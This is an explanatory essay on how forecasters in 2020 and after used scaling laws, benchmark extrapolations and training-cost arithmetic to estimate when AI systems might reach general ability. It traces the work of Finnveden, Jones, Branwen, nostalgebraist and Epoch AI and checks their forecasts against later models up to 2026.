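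The experiment shows that text makes a small amount of Python more useful for training, since each added character of Python was worth about three and a half characters without the text. But if Python hidden in the text gained as much, a trace of under 0.1% could have produced the whole original result. It therefore remains unclear how much a model gains from training text that contains no examples of the task, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

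Hernandez and colleagues also measured transfer between only one pair of subjects, English and Python. They argued that the two are far enough apart to stand for other distant pairs, though they noted that programs contain English in their comments and function names, which a model can predict to lower part of its loss on Python. The results are least reliable for the smallest samples, where the GPT-3 estimate starts, because training on them ended before the learning rate had finished its planned warm-up. Every model learned by predicting the next token, so the paper has no results for reinforcement learning, some of which long-horizon work would probably need. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* (2023) describes later reinforcement learning experiments on video games and a toy task, where the horizon acts as a multiplier on the amount of training needed and can change forecasts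 a great deal. Those experiments did not measure transfer.

### A gap that more text does not close

The most direct later test came from Epoch AI. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, held the size of the model fixed at 2.8 billion parameters and varied the amount of pretraining, which the OpenAI law leaves out. He took 15 snapshots of one model from different points in its training, fine-tuned each on small samples from five collections of data, and fitted the 750 results with a formula that other researchers had used for images:

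L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the irreducible loss on the new data. The exponents differ from those in the 2021 law. As p grows without limit, the first term in the bracket vanishes, leaving G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. If G is large, a model pretrained on unlimited text still has to learn the new subject from examples of that subject.

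| Data for fine-tuning | Transfer gap G | Loss left above the floor after unlimited pretraining, at f = 1,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies from a fictional world | 2.57 | 1.10 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.55 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The last column is calculated from the fitted constants. On the invented biographies, the model's loss would stay more than a nat above the best possible loss no matter how much general text it was trained on, and halving the remaining gap would take about 280 times more biographies. The mathematics papers have the smallest gap, which may be zero given the uncertainty in the fit.

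However, G does not cleanly measure how strange a subject is. The cat genome is unlike anything in ordinary text but has a small gap. Barnett explains this by the genome's high irreducible loss, 2.68 nats per token, which leaves little for any model to learn. Random digits would have a small gap for the same reason.

The 2021 and 2024 laws describe different changes, so the later one does not refute the earlier. Hernandez and colleagues enlarged the model and kept the text fixed, while Barnett added text and kept the model fixed, because varying its size as well would have cost too much. Barnett thinks it plausible that the gap that persists at 2.8 billion parameters shrinks in larger models. He also warns that his results don't show how hard particular jobs are to automate. *Scaling laws literature review*, Villalobos's survey of dozens of papers for Epoch AI, found no simple universal law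 for transfer between arbitrary tasks, so the exponent of 0.38 that Shah borrowed may hold only for Python.

The practical dispute has since moved from code to ordinary work. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits how fast they can spread. Cotra asks in reply whether better transfer from fields with plentiful data might remove that need. Judging by Barnett's figures, the answer will probably differ from job to job. The mathematics papers were new but written in a style common in the model's training data, and training on more text was nearly enough for it to do well on them. The facts about the fictional world appeared nowhere else, much like the customers, habits and unwritten rules of a particular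 firm.

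## Projecting GPT-3's benchmark scores to larger models

A forecaster who accepts the loss curves still has to work out what a model with a given loss can do. Branwen's answer was the pretraining thesis, which holds that the last improvements in prediction come only from understanding. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives further examples of the errors a model makes without that understanding, such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will "melt" or failing to see what each guest at a dinner is scheming for. A model that predicted every text as well as an educated person would no longer make these mistakes, and it could replace people in any job that consists of writing.

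He compared the last fractions of a bit to the decisions of a lifetime. Nearly everyone can carry a mug of tea downstairs. People differ mainly in how they handle rare choices, where one mistake among millions can put someone in prison. A small improvement in the average may matter a great deal if it comes from those choices.

Branwen called this argument "logically impeccable", but until GPT-3 he had doubted that it would hold at any affordable scale. GPT-3's success is a reason to believe that ability rises as loss falls, but it doesn't show how much ability rises for a given drop in loss. In December 2020 Branwen noted that almost no researcher had been willing to say on record what models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do.

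One way to convert a model's loss into a measure of ability could be the length of text over which the model can pass for a human writer. Epoch AI built a forecasting method on this idea in 2023. As Sempere (2023) outlines it, the method assumes that a model can program if nobody can tell its code from an expert programmer's, and it applies the same reasoning to other abilities. The reducible loss is the average evidence per token of human text, for an ideal judge, that a person wrote the text rather than the model. A judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs 4.6 nats of evidence, the natural logarithm of 100. That takes about 46 tokens at a reducible loss of 0.1 nats per token, and about 4,600 at 0.001.

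The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a model could write excellent code in a style that is obviously a machine's. The method's dates will therefore tend to be too late. The method also requires a value for the irreducible loss of language, which nobody knows precisely.

### From test scores to FLOP and dollars

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (December 2020), Finnveden examined how test scores had changed with the loss, rather than what the loss means. He used the few-shot scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper.

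Finnveden plotted benchmark scores against loss rather than model size. OpenAI had trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones could use efficiently. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a line through scores plotted against size would understate how much size helps. Plotting against loss assumes that two models with equal loss are about equally able, even if one reached that loss through more parameters and the other through more text.

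He then made the tests comparable by rescaling each score:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a test with four choices, random guessing scores 25% on average. If the maximum is 95%, a model that gets 60% right is halfway between chance and the maximum, so its rescaled score is 50%. Where a human score existed, Finnveden set the maximum about 5% above it. He found no good data for translation, so he guessed the maximum.

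OpenAI's average score across the benchmarks curved sharply upwards at the largest model size. Finnveden traced much of this to the ten arithmetic benchmarks, where scores jumped at that size. He sorted the benchmarks into eleven categories and weighted each equally, which removed most of the upward curve. He admitted that this was hardly ideal, because the eight SuperGLUE tests together now counted for as much as a single set of word analogies from a college entrance exam.

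Scores in most categories rose at similar rates and looked fairly straight when plotted against the logarithm of the loss. He extended these trends with both straight lines and S-shaped curves that flatten towards the maximum score. He thought the S-curves were the more sensible median guess, though more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it.

To estimate the compute needed to reach a given loss, he used Kaplan and colleagues' formula for loss as a function of both parameters and tokens, because their simpler compute law was expected to break down at around a trillion parameters. For models beyond that size, he calculated the compute for a single pass over the training text. For GPT-3, the method gives about a sixth of the training compute OpenAI used. Another set of constants from the same paper would have made his final estimates two to five times higher. He priced the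 compute at 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

| Training compute compared with GPT-3 | Rough cost at 2020 prices | Finnveden's view of near-maximum scores across the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | $100 million | Would be somewhat surprising |
| 1,000 times | $1 billion | About the earliest plausible point |
| 10,000 times | $10 billion | Might happen |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | $100 billion to $1 trillion | More likely than not |

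Better algorithms, partly offset by a shortage of good text, might cut the last figure to between $10 billion and $100 billion. Five to ten years of cheaper hardware might bring it down to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

He expected a model at that level to be more than good enough to automate customer service, telemarketing, a personal assistant's bookings and routine emails, and research chores such as finding citations, although companies might take years to adopt it. He did not expect it to automate most of the economy. The model also had to be cheap to run. GPT-3 cost one cent for 250 tokens, so if price rose in proportion to size, a model about 180 times larger would cost a cent a word, roughly the same as paying someone $10 an hour to process 15 words a minute.

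### What the projection implied for AGI

None of the benchmarks is hard for an educated adult. In one, a reader must work out whether Robert or Samuel had less time to get ready for school, given when each woke up. Finnveden wrote that no score on such tests would be much direct evidence about long-term planning or original science. Models also often solve a benchmark by exploiting statistical quirks in its questions, so he would not have been very impressed by a specially trained model that reached human level on one, but would have been much more impressed by a single model that did so on nearly all of them from 100 examples or fewer.

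He extended this to AGI using Cotra's framework, which assumes that a network needs about as many parameters for a long task as for a short one, but more compute to train. The size at which models master short tasks is then a guess at the size AGI would need. His estimate came out close to Cotra's median, which she had based on the brain. Bergal, who had complained in the Alignment Newsletter that nobody knew how loss related to useful work, took the agreement between the two estimates as a sign that they were in the right range.

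The agreement is weaker than it looks, because mastering these benchmarks is only loosely related to matching humans on all short tasks. The tests cover only language, and researchers keep replacing solved tests with harder ones. On the other hand, somebody might find a much better way to reach the same level than scaling up GPT-3. Finnveden thought that, on balance, his method was slightly more likely to overestimate the necessary size.

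Arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI did not fit the pattern, because their scores hardly moved until the largest model sizes. Finnveden thought arithmetic and unscrambling were narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the trick. If so, they are weak evidence of general ability. He came to think that scaling alone was less likely to produce a big surprise, and that progress was less likely to stop suddenly. This supports expecting steady progress towards AGI, but makes an abrupt arrival after one or two more models somewhat less likely.

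### Human-level word prediction at 10^30 FLOP

In a footnote to his essay, Branwen tried a cruder extrapolation to estimate how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as a person. The only benchmark he could use with both human and GPT figures was LAMBADA, the task of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-2's perplexity on it was 8.6 and GPT-3's was 3.0, or 1.92 with examples in the prompt. OpenAI had put human perplexity at between 1 and 2 without giving a source. Branwen concluded that GPT-3 made about twice as much error as a human.

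In an extrapolation he himself called irresponsible, he then assumed that the same ratio held for web text, so that human loss would be 0.86 against GPT-3's 1.73. By the GPT-3 formula, a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to reach that loss, or about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, a run would use that much around 2027. If the cost of a fixed level of performance instead halved every 16 months, such a model would cost $1 billion in 2038.

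Finnveden objected that Branwen had measured the gap to human performance on LAMBADA but projected progress at the rate for general word prediction, although LAMBADA scores were improving much faster. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, loss on LAMBADA roughly halved, from 2.15 nats to 1.10 (perplexities of 8.6 and 3.0), while loss on web text fell by only about a quarter. Branwen had also ignored the expected breakdown of the compute scaling law and relied on an unsourced human score. Finnveden extrapolated that models might match paid online workers on the tests closest to plain word prediction at about 10^27 FLOP if progress continued as before. For LAMBADA, he estimated about 10^30 FLOP if progress slowed to the rate for general word prediction.

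A thousandfold difference in compute corresponds to many years on any plausible spending trend. The human figure is so imprecise that GPT-3's 1.92 already falls within OpenAI's range for people. Under one set of assumptions, 10^30 is how far the curve would have to extend, but it is weak evidence about when a model could do a person's work.

### Whether feasible scaling adds enough ability

The most careful attack on the step from loss to ability came from nostalgebraist, who drafted *larger language models may disappoint you* in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November, with notes on what he no longer believed. He states the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

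1. Developers can keep lowering the loss with more compute and data, so somebody will.
2. The loss may keep falling until only the true unpredictability of text remains.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities, since it could write a textbook on advanced mathematics or imitate both sides of a debate between leading economists.
4. Each affordable increase in scale makes a model noticeably smarter.

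He accepted the first three. The fourth turns a fact about the limit into a forecast. The scaling laws matter for the next few years if a model needs one more order of magnitude of compute to become noticeably smarter, but not if it needs a hundred orders of magnitude. The abilities that people associate with AGI might even depend on a reduction in loss too small to measure.

According to nostalgebraist, the enthusiasts' only evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and he thought nobody had tested this properly. An experimenter testing whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end, but a language model has no such incentive to show what it can do. Its training rewards it for continuing a text as the writer would, including the writer's mistakes. Prompting therefore tends to understate what any model knows. It can also overstate the gain from size, because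 larger models are better at inferring the task from the prompt. He preferred fine-tuning, or training a second system to draw on the language model, because both give the network a direct signal of what the experimenter wants.

He also argued from the loss itself. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss on it by 0.69 nats, while raising it from 50% to 51% lowers it by 0.02. Training therefore improves a model's weakest areas first and spreads its capacity widely. He inferred that nearly every ability appears early at a mediocre level and then improves slowly, so a larger model has the same abilities with fewer lapses. OpenAI had reported that a model with 100 million parameters identified every American president as George Washington, and that models needed about 3 billion to learn their order. When nostalgebraist prompted smaller GPT-2 models with a list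 of presidents and their dates, the right name was often among their ten most likely answers. A graph that counts only the top answer does not show this gradual improvement.

He forecast that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate all the routine language work one could imagine automating with GPT-3, but their abstract reasoning would achieve little. As an example of GPT-3 losing coherence, he cited a Harry Potter film summary by the model in which Dumbledore dies and is later alive in hospital. He thought a larger model would stay coherent for longer but eventually fail just as completely.

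His notes from November weaken parts of this. When he wrote the draft, he hadn't absorbed a new method that tunes the prompt automatically and makes GPT models competitive with fine-tuned models of similar size. He also didn't know about BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many contributors. Its organisers had shown early results for four example tasks, and scores on two of them jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

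### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The researcher janus, one of the enthusiasts, replied under the essay that smooth improvement can produce jumps in performance because many tasks have many steps. If a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it, a model that chooses an acceptable token 90% of the time finishes the task about 3 times in 100,000. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%.

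In his answer, nostalgebraist pointed out that ordinary text is also a long chain of steps, yet its quality improves smoothly. He thought this was because the steps are easy enough that even small models get nearly all of them acceptably right, and because an odd word choice doesn't ruin a text. The argument applies only where accuracy on a single step is passing through the critical range. He thought passing through that range might explain GPT-3's jump in arithmetic.

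The same calculation supports a well-known argument, made by Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, that some sudden jumps come from the choice of metric. If a test marks a five-character answer correct only when every character is right, a model with 50% accuracy per character scores 3%, one with 80% scores 33% and one with 95% scores 77%. A test that gave credit for each character would show a steady rise. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report that changing the metric in this way can remove some jumps, but that later research found jumps that no such change removes.

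Where the reply holds, it helps forecasters, who can track accuracy per step and anticipate a jump. The jump is still real for an employer, who can't use an invoice with one wrong digit. Bergal similarly argued that because most jobs need a mixture of skills, much of the automation might arrive together, once a system is fairly general.

The other complaint was that the tests measure the wrong things, and better metrics would not have fixed that. Branwen, who was enthusiastic about GPT-3, thought its scores gave readers no reason to expect the jokes and stories it could write. Like nostalgebraist, he wanted harder and more flexible tests. If they were right, Finnveden's curves could still predict scores, but the scores would be a doubtful guide to AGI.

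### Checks against PaLM and GPT-4

In April 2022 Google described PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about eight times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden added it to his graph in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* without refitting the curves. PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE, made large gains on ANLI, and was on the trend for common sense and reading. It was below the trend on pronoun puzzles, general-knowledge questions and passage completion. Its average performance was almost exactly on the trend.

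He did not draw strong conclusions from this, because his weights for the categories were arbitrary and he had to infer PaLM's loss from its size and data, as Google had not reported a figure comparable with GPT-3's. Two years of better algorithms should also have put PaLM above a trend based on 2020 methods, so an average score on the trend line was arguably a little disappointing. Chinchilla's more efficient training method, published a few days before, also moved forecasts based on benchmarks earlier, but it moved forecasts that start from a brain-sized network later, because such a network would need far more text.

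In 2023 he redrew the graph with Chinchilla's law, refitted the curves to include PaLM, and added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. PaLM-2 was again close to the average trend. For GPT-4 he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 64 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of his more than twenty benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the curve on school science questions, matched it on everyday events, and fell short on pronoun puzzles and on reading questions that require arithmetic. Its average was on the trend. He judged from the older, fuller graph that models needed about 10 times more compute to reach 90% of the maximum and about 1,000 times more to reach 95%.

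The projections have a good record for a method that relies on so many guesses. Curves fitted to the GPT-3 models matched the average score of PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute. Curves fitted to those models and PaLM matched the average score of GPT-4, which used about eight times PaLM's compute. But the later checks used tests that models had almost mastered, where any reasonable curve has to flatten, and they didn't test whether good scores brought AGI closer.

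### Averages and single tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the approach more systematically on 36 models of 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers fitted S-curves to the weaker models' scores and used them to predict the stronger models' scores. When predicting average scores for models with ten times more compute, they were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew with distance. The researchers expected models to pass human level on BIG-Bench, which they put at 80%, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP of efficiently used compute, about 190 times as much as GPT-3 used.

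Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was under 10% for more than half of them, but much larger for a few. The method also needs some models that score above chance, because a curve fitted only to near-chance scores cannot show when scores will start to rise.

Lourie and colleagues got less encouraging results when they re-examined 46 tasks from a study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores tracked loss along a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, had no trend, fell with scale, rose and then fell, or jumped. Results could also depend on details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, the scores of one research team's models rose and then fell while those of another's followed a clean curve, partly because the teams had offered different numbers of answer choices.

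Even the choice of text for measuring the loss mattered. On one test, models trained on two different web collections fell on the same curve when researchers measured the loss on web text, but one collection looked far better than the other when they measured it on program code. Finnveden avoided this problem until he added PaLM, because his earlier models all came from one family with the same training text.

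In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately loss can be converted into benchmark scores. They predicted scores on 66 tasks with S-shaped curves much like Finnveden's, using the true future loss so that any error came from the conversion. The error averaged 3.56 percentage points. It was around four times as high on model families the curves had not been fitted to as on new runs of familiar models.

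They then trained a small neural network to forecast the scores from a model's earlier scores and its loss on each individual token, with an error of 1.99 points. Per-token losses can distinguish two models that have the same average loss when one is better at common words and the other at rare ones. On eight of ten well-known tests, a version of the network that saw only past scores beat one that also saw the average loss. So the average loss, which the 2020 argument bases its whole forecast on, may add little once past scores on the task are available. However, these predictions covered the later part of individual training runs, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, and projecting across several orders of magnitude is a different problem.

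The studies agree that averages over many tasks are much easier to forecast than particular abilities. Forecasting these averages should help predict AGI if AGI is roughly a high average over a very wide range of tasks. But if AGI depends on a few abilities, such as planning a research project, a smooth average could hide how those abilities are progressing.

### Abilities in late 2026

By late 2026, models were doing things that none of Finnveden's benchmarks could have measured. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems. By then AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and an automatic checker scores them, had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers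 with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. AI systems have since proved long-open theorems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

These results refute nostalgebraist's forecast that language models would make little progress in abstract reasoning. They also exceed what Finnveden expected from models that had mastered his benchmarks.

The 2020 method deserves only part of the credit for predicting this. It projected the scores of models that were trained only to predict text and that answered immediately. Later developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and let models reason at length before answering. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both credited new reinforcement learning methods and more reasoning at run time for their Olympiad results. Long reasoning also addresses the weakness that janus described, because a model that can correct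 a bad step doesn't need to get every step right the first time.

Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to quantify each part's contribution. Pretraining still matters because both additions start from a pretrained model. But the hardest results, such as the new proofs, probably depended most on the additions, because a text predictor that had to answer at once could not have searched for a proof.

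## GPT-3's training cost against the budgets of companies and states

Finnveden's projections extended to models that would cost billions of dollars, which could bring AGI closer only if someone paid for them. In July 2020, two months after OpenAI described GPT-3, Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that several companies could already afford a system a hundred times larger than GPT-3, and that GPT-3 would prompt them to build one within months.

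The gap between GPT-3's training cost and the budgets of large companies and states was a reason to expect AGI sooner for anyone who had expected training runs to grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a hundredfold increase takes about 13 years and a thousandfold increase about 20. A company that raises its budget a hundredfold can get the first increase as soon as it has bought and connected the chips.

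### Jones's arithmetic

Jones first estimated the price of compute. The V100, an Nvidia chip for data centres, cost about $10,000 and performed 30 trillion operations per second (30 teraflops). One petaflop per second therefore took about 33 chips, which cost $333,000. Spread over a year of use, that came to $913 a day, or roughly $1,000 per petaflop-day.

At that price, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days would cost $3.6 million. Jones used an existing estimate of $5 million, which is about right if the chips ran at two thirds of their rated speed, and guessed that staff cost another $10 million. In *AI and Compute*, a CSET analysis, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated a cost of $1.65 million for rented Google chips running at full speed throughout, but thought that about $4.6 million was probably more accurate.

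Jones also estimated how cheap compute could get. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, cost $1,000 and reached 125 teraflops on its neural-network circuits. Eight cards provided a petaflop per second for $8,000, or $22 a day over a year, which Jones rounded up to $25. At that price, training GPT-3 would have cost about $90,000. He attributed much of the gap between this price and cloud prices to what Nvidia, as a near-monopolist, could charge cloud companies. He also strongly suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from getting compute this cheaply, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

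Jones compared these costs with the budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, meaning buildings and equipment. He rounded the total of $120 billion down to $100 billion. Training a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would cost $500 million at his price, so a budget of $1 billion, or 1% of the three companies' yearly spending, would be twice what was needed. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that he thought was much further from the market.

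He called his reasoning beyond that point "theorycrafting". He also priced a thousandfold increase at $1 billion, which is possible only if a petaflop-day costs about $275, between his usual price and his lowest. If the resulting model were obviously better than people at a wide range of paid work, he expected investment to grow until the largest models took a substantial share of the world's output. That would allow another thousandfold increase, up to $1 trillion for one model, which he compared to the Apollo programme's share of GDP. He did not think existing markets could raise that much, though a government might, or companies that AI had already made enormously rich. If the thousandfold increase did not produce a model that rivalled people, he expected growth to slow to the pace at which chips improved.

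The arithmetic shows what a company could try, but Jones did not calculate whether a model a thousand times the scale of GPT-3 would be anything like AGI. He only thought it plausible that such a model would outperform people across much of the economy.

### The Manhattan Project and the missing conviction

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen compared GPT-3's cost with the budgets of large science projects. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1946, or $28 billion after inflation. Branwen estimated that GPT-3 had cost roughly a ten-thousandth as much, and that a model a hundred times larger would cost about a hundredth as much. IBM reputedly spent more than $5 million on the final version of its chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and particle physicists were asking for $24 billion. Branwen concluded that the world's computers and science budgets could have produced GPT-3 decades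 earlier, and asked what people could build now but did not care to.

He saw a further overhang in the gap between the computation needed to train a model and to run it. A company with the hardware to train a model can run thousands of copies on the same machines. It can also adapt the model to related tasks with little extra computation, or use it to train smaller models that need as little as a hundredth of the computation. One reader of Jones's essay found this gap reassuring, reasoning that a system that costs millions to train could not quickly retrain itself. Branwen replied that it would not need to, since GPT-3 already picked up tasks from a few examples.

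If large models were so cheap, it was odd that Google, which had invented the transformer, had not built one first. A reader raised this with Jones, saying that Google and DeepMind "aren't stupid". Branwen answered that they had the hardware, the money and the people but did not believe in scaling. In his view, Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory, was too interested in products, and DeepMind expected to build AGI piece by piece. OpenAI had no patron as rich as Google, so it bet on scaling and set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money. Branwen quoted Sutskever as saying that conviction is needed as well as data and compute.

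By 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, no other model had come near GPT-3 in size, and no other dense model had passed the previous record of 17 billion parameters. That fits Branwen's explanation, but it would fit equally well if managers had considered the idea and judged it a bad investment. Another reader made the case against investing to Jones, arguing that massive compute would have improved the AI methods of 1997 without making them useful, and that the same might be true of the methods of 2020. Jones put the chance of this at 30% or more, but thought a company that agreed with him would still be foolish not to spend a billion dollars on the other 70%, because it could be first to a trillion-dollar technology.

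His reply assumes that the first company could keep the profits, which the reader had doubted, and that somebody inside the company could make the decision. A third reader wondered how many people at Google could approve even $15 million, and what Google would use GPT-3 for. Branwen suggested better search and advertising, where small improvements are worth billions.

In 2021 Branwen narrowed his claim, writing that GPT-3 had used up the overhang in ordinary industrial research budgets and that a much larger model would need funding on another scale. This seems to explain the delay better than a lack of vision does. A research group can find $5 million, but spending a billion dollars requires approval from executives who have other uses for the money.

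### The constraints Jones listed

Jones knew that something other than money might hold companies back. The biggest threat to his argument was the predicted break in the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that their formulas would contradict each other near 10,000 petaflop-days. At Jones's price, a run of that size would cost $10 million, less than three times as much as GPT-3, so if loss had stopped falling there, most of the overhang would have been useless. Jones guessed that the limit came from the short passages of 1,024 tokens used in the experiments. GPT-4 was later trained with far more compute, about 230,000 petaflop-days by Epoch AI's estimate, and by then the Chinchilla paper's formulas had replaced the earlier ones.

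He also worried about the length of text a model can read at once, because the computation needed for basic attention grows with the square of the length. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens. He thought novel-length inputs were very unlikely, but models can now read whole novels.

Data has mattered more than Jones expected. He assumed that the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books hold more words than that, and he would have been surprised to see data run short. But books in libraries are not necessarily available as training data, and Chinchilla's recipe raised the requirement to about 32 trillion tokens. In 2024 Fortune still listed data as a possible limit. Developers responded partly by generating synthetic data. *Final training runs account for a minority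 of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) includes this among the large costs that come before a final training run.

Jones could not decide whether worrying about networking was sensible or silly. Connecting 500 chips is already hard, and a run a thousand times larger would need 500,000. Lohn and Musser considered networking arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Their example was Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters and was too big for any single chip. Each copy occupied 280 chips, with the layers divided among 35 servers and each layer split across eight chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and at large scale they spend much of their time idle, waiting for those results. Some experts doubted that developers could spread a transformer over many more chips. Developers have since done so, at least up to the scale of Grok-3, which the company xAI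 released in February 2025. It was the first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10^26 FLOP, over 300 times GPT-3's compute.

Jones judged the supply of chips well. The V100s used to train GPT-3 came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a run a hundred times larger would take a whole quarter's sales. If several companies attempted such runs at once, they would exhaust the supply, and manufacturers could not expand it within months. Newer chips eased the problem for any one run. Lohn and Musser calculated that training a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters would take 7,600 of them a year, a tiny fraction of the chips then going into data centres. But every other use of AI competes for the same chips, and shortages have persisted. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion in October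 2026 because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

Another worry was that competition could remove the profit. Trained models have no protection like a drug patent, so if many companies build one, the price falls towards the cost of running it. Jones doubted that this would matter while so much human work remained to be replaced. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. In September 2026, *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reported that mid-tier models offered 90% of the best models' ability at a sixth of the cost. Companies nevertheless kept investing, so Jones's judgement has held up so far.

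The falling prices also dealt with his last concern, the cost of running a large model. From the electricity figure in the GPT-3 paper, he estimated 500 pages of output per dollar, so a model a thousand times larger would cost $2 a page, which he considered cheap next to a human writer. The number of answers people want has turned out to be a greater burden than the price of each one. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

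### Growth in training compute and its limits

Two years before Jones wrote, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) had given people a different reason to expect very large training runs. The compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing itself. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers learning to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The hardware for the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop soon.

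Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth in compute "astoundingly fast". According to *On AI and Compute*, he thought it was unsustainable but expected compute to pass some interesting milestones first. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, objected that people could just as easily read the data as a reason to expect AGI later. People had already seen how much AI improved in those years, and if that improvement took 300,000 times more compute, each further multiplication of compute will probably improve AI less than they had assumed.

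Garfinkel's argument also applies to Jones's overhang. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, while training compute grew by five and a half from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Someone unimpressed by the progress of those years had little reason to expect AGI from another three orders of magnitude. Jones could fairly reply that GPT-3 had shown what compute can achieve when a developer uses it on text, but that reply depends on what GPT-3 could do, not on how much money was available.

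Growth in training compute had already slowed. AlphaGo Zero took an estimated 1,860 petaflop-days in 2017, and GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute two and a half years later. Lohn and Musser calculated that the old trend implied a run of 20,000 petaflop-days by the time GPT-3 appeared, and one of more than a million by the end of 2021. The second run would have cost over $450 million. The closest they found was a plan by Nvidia researchers for a trillion-parameter model, which would have taken 42,000 petaflop-days.

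They then calculated what would have happened if the trend had resumed. At constant prices, the largest training run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027. They concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it had not already done so.

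Lohn and Musser's estimate supported Jones's view that a hundredfold run was affordable. They priced a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters at about $200 million, well below his $1 billion. Their calculation also shows how quickly developers could use up an overhang of unspent money. If compute doubles every 3.4 months, it grows a hundredfold in less than two years and a thousandfold in less than three. After that, growth depends on cheaper chips, better algorithms, or AI that earns enough to pay for more. The unspent money is therefore a reason to put more probability on AGI in the years when companies are spending it, and less on the years just after.

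Slower growth has postponed the limit. Lennart Heim, who researches compute governance, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than American GDP around the mid-2030s. He told Fortune that a model would have to be very capable before anyone spent even 1% of GDP on training it. Jones had set a similar condition for spending more than a billion dollars.

### The forecast of hundredfold projects

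Jones had predicted projects a hundred times larger than GPT-3 at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". Nine months later, a reader pointed out that Google had published a model with many more parameters than GPT-3, but that nobody had publicised a run using close to 100 times its compute. Jones agreed. He called his essay "shrill", regretted not making more concrete predictions, and wrote that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". He still saw a substantial chance of a run with ten times GPT-3's compute within the next 18 months, but thought one with a hundred times was very unlikely.

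That revised forecast was nearly right. PaLM, with about eight times GPT-3's compute, appeared a year later. GPT-4, with an estimated 64 times GPT-3's compute, followed in March 2023, more than two and a half years after the essay. Grok-3, released in early 2025, used well over 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.

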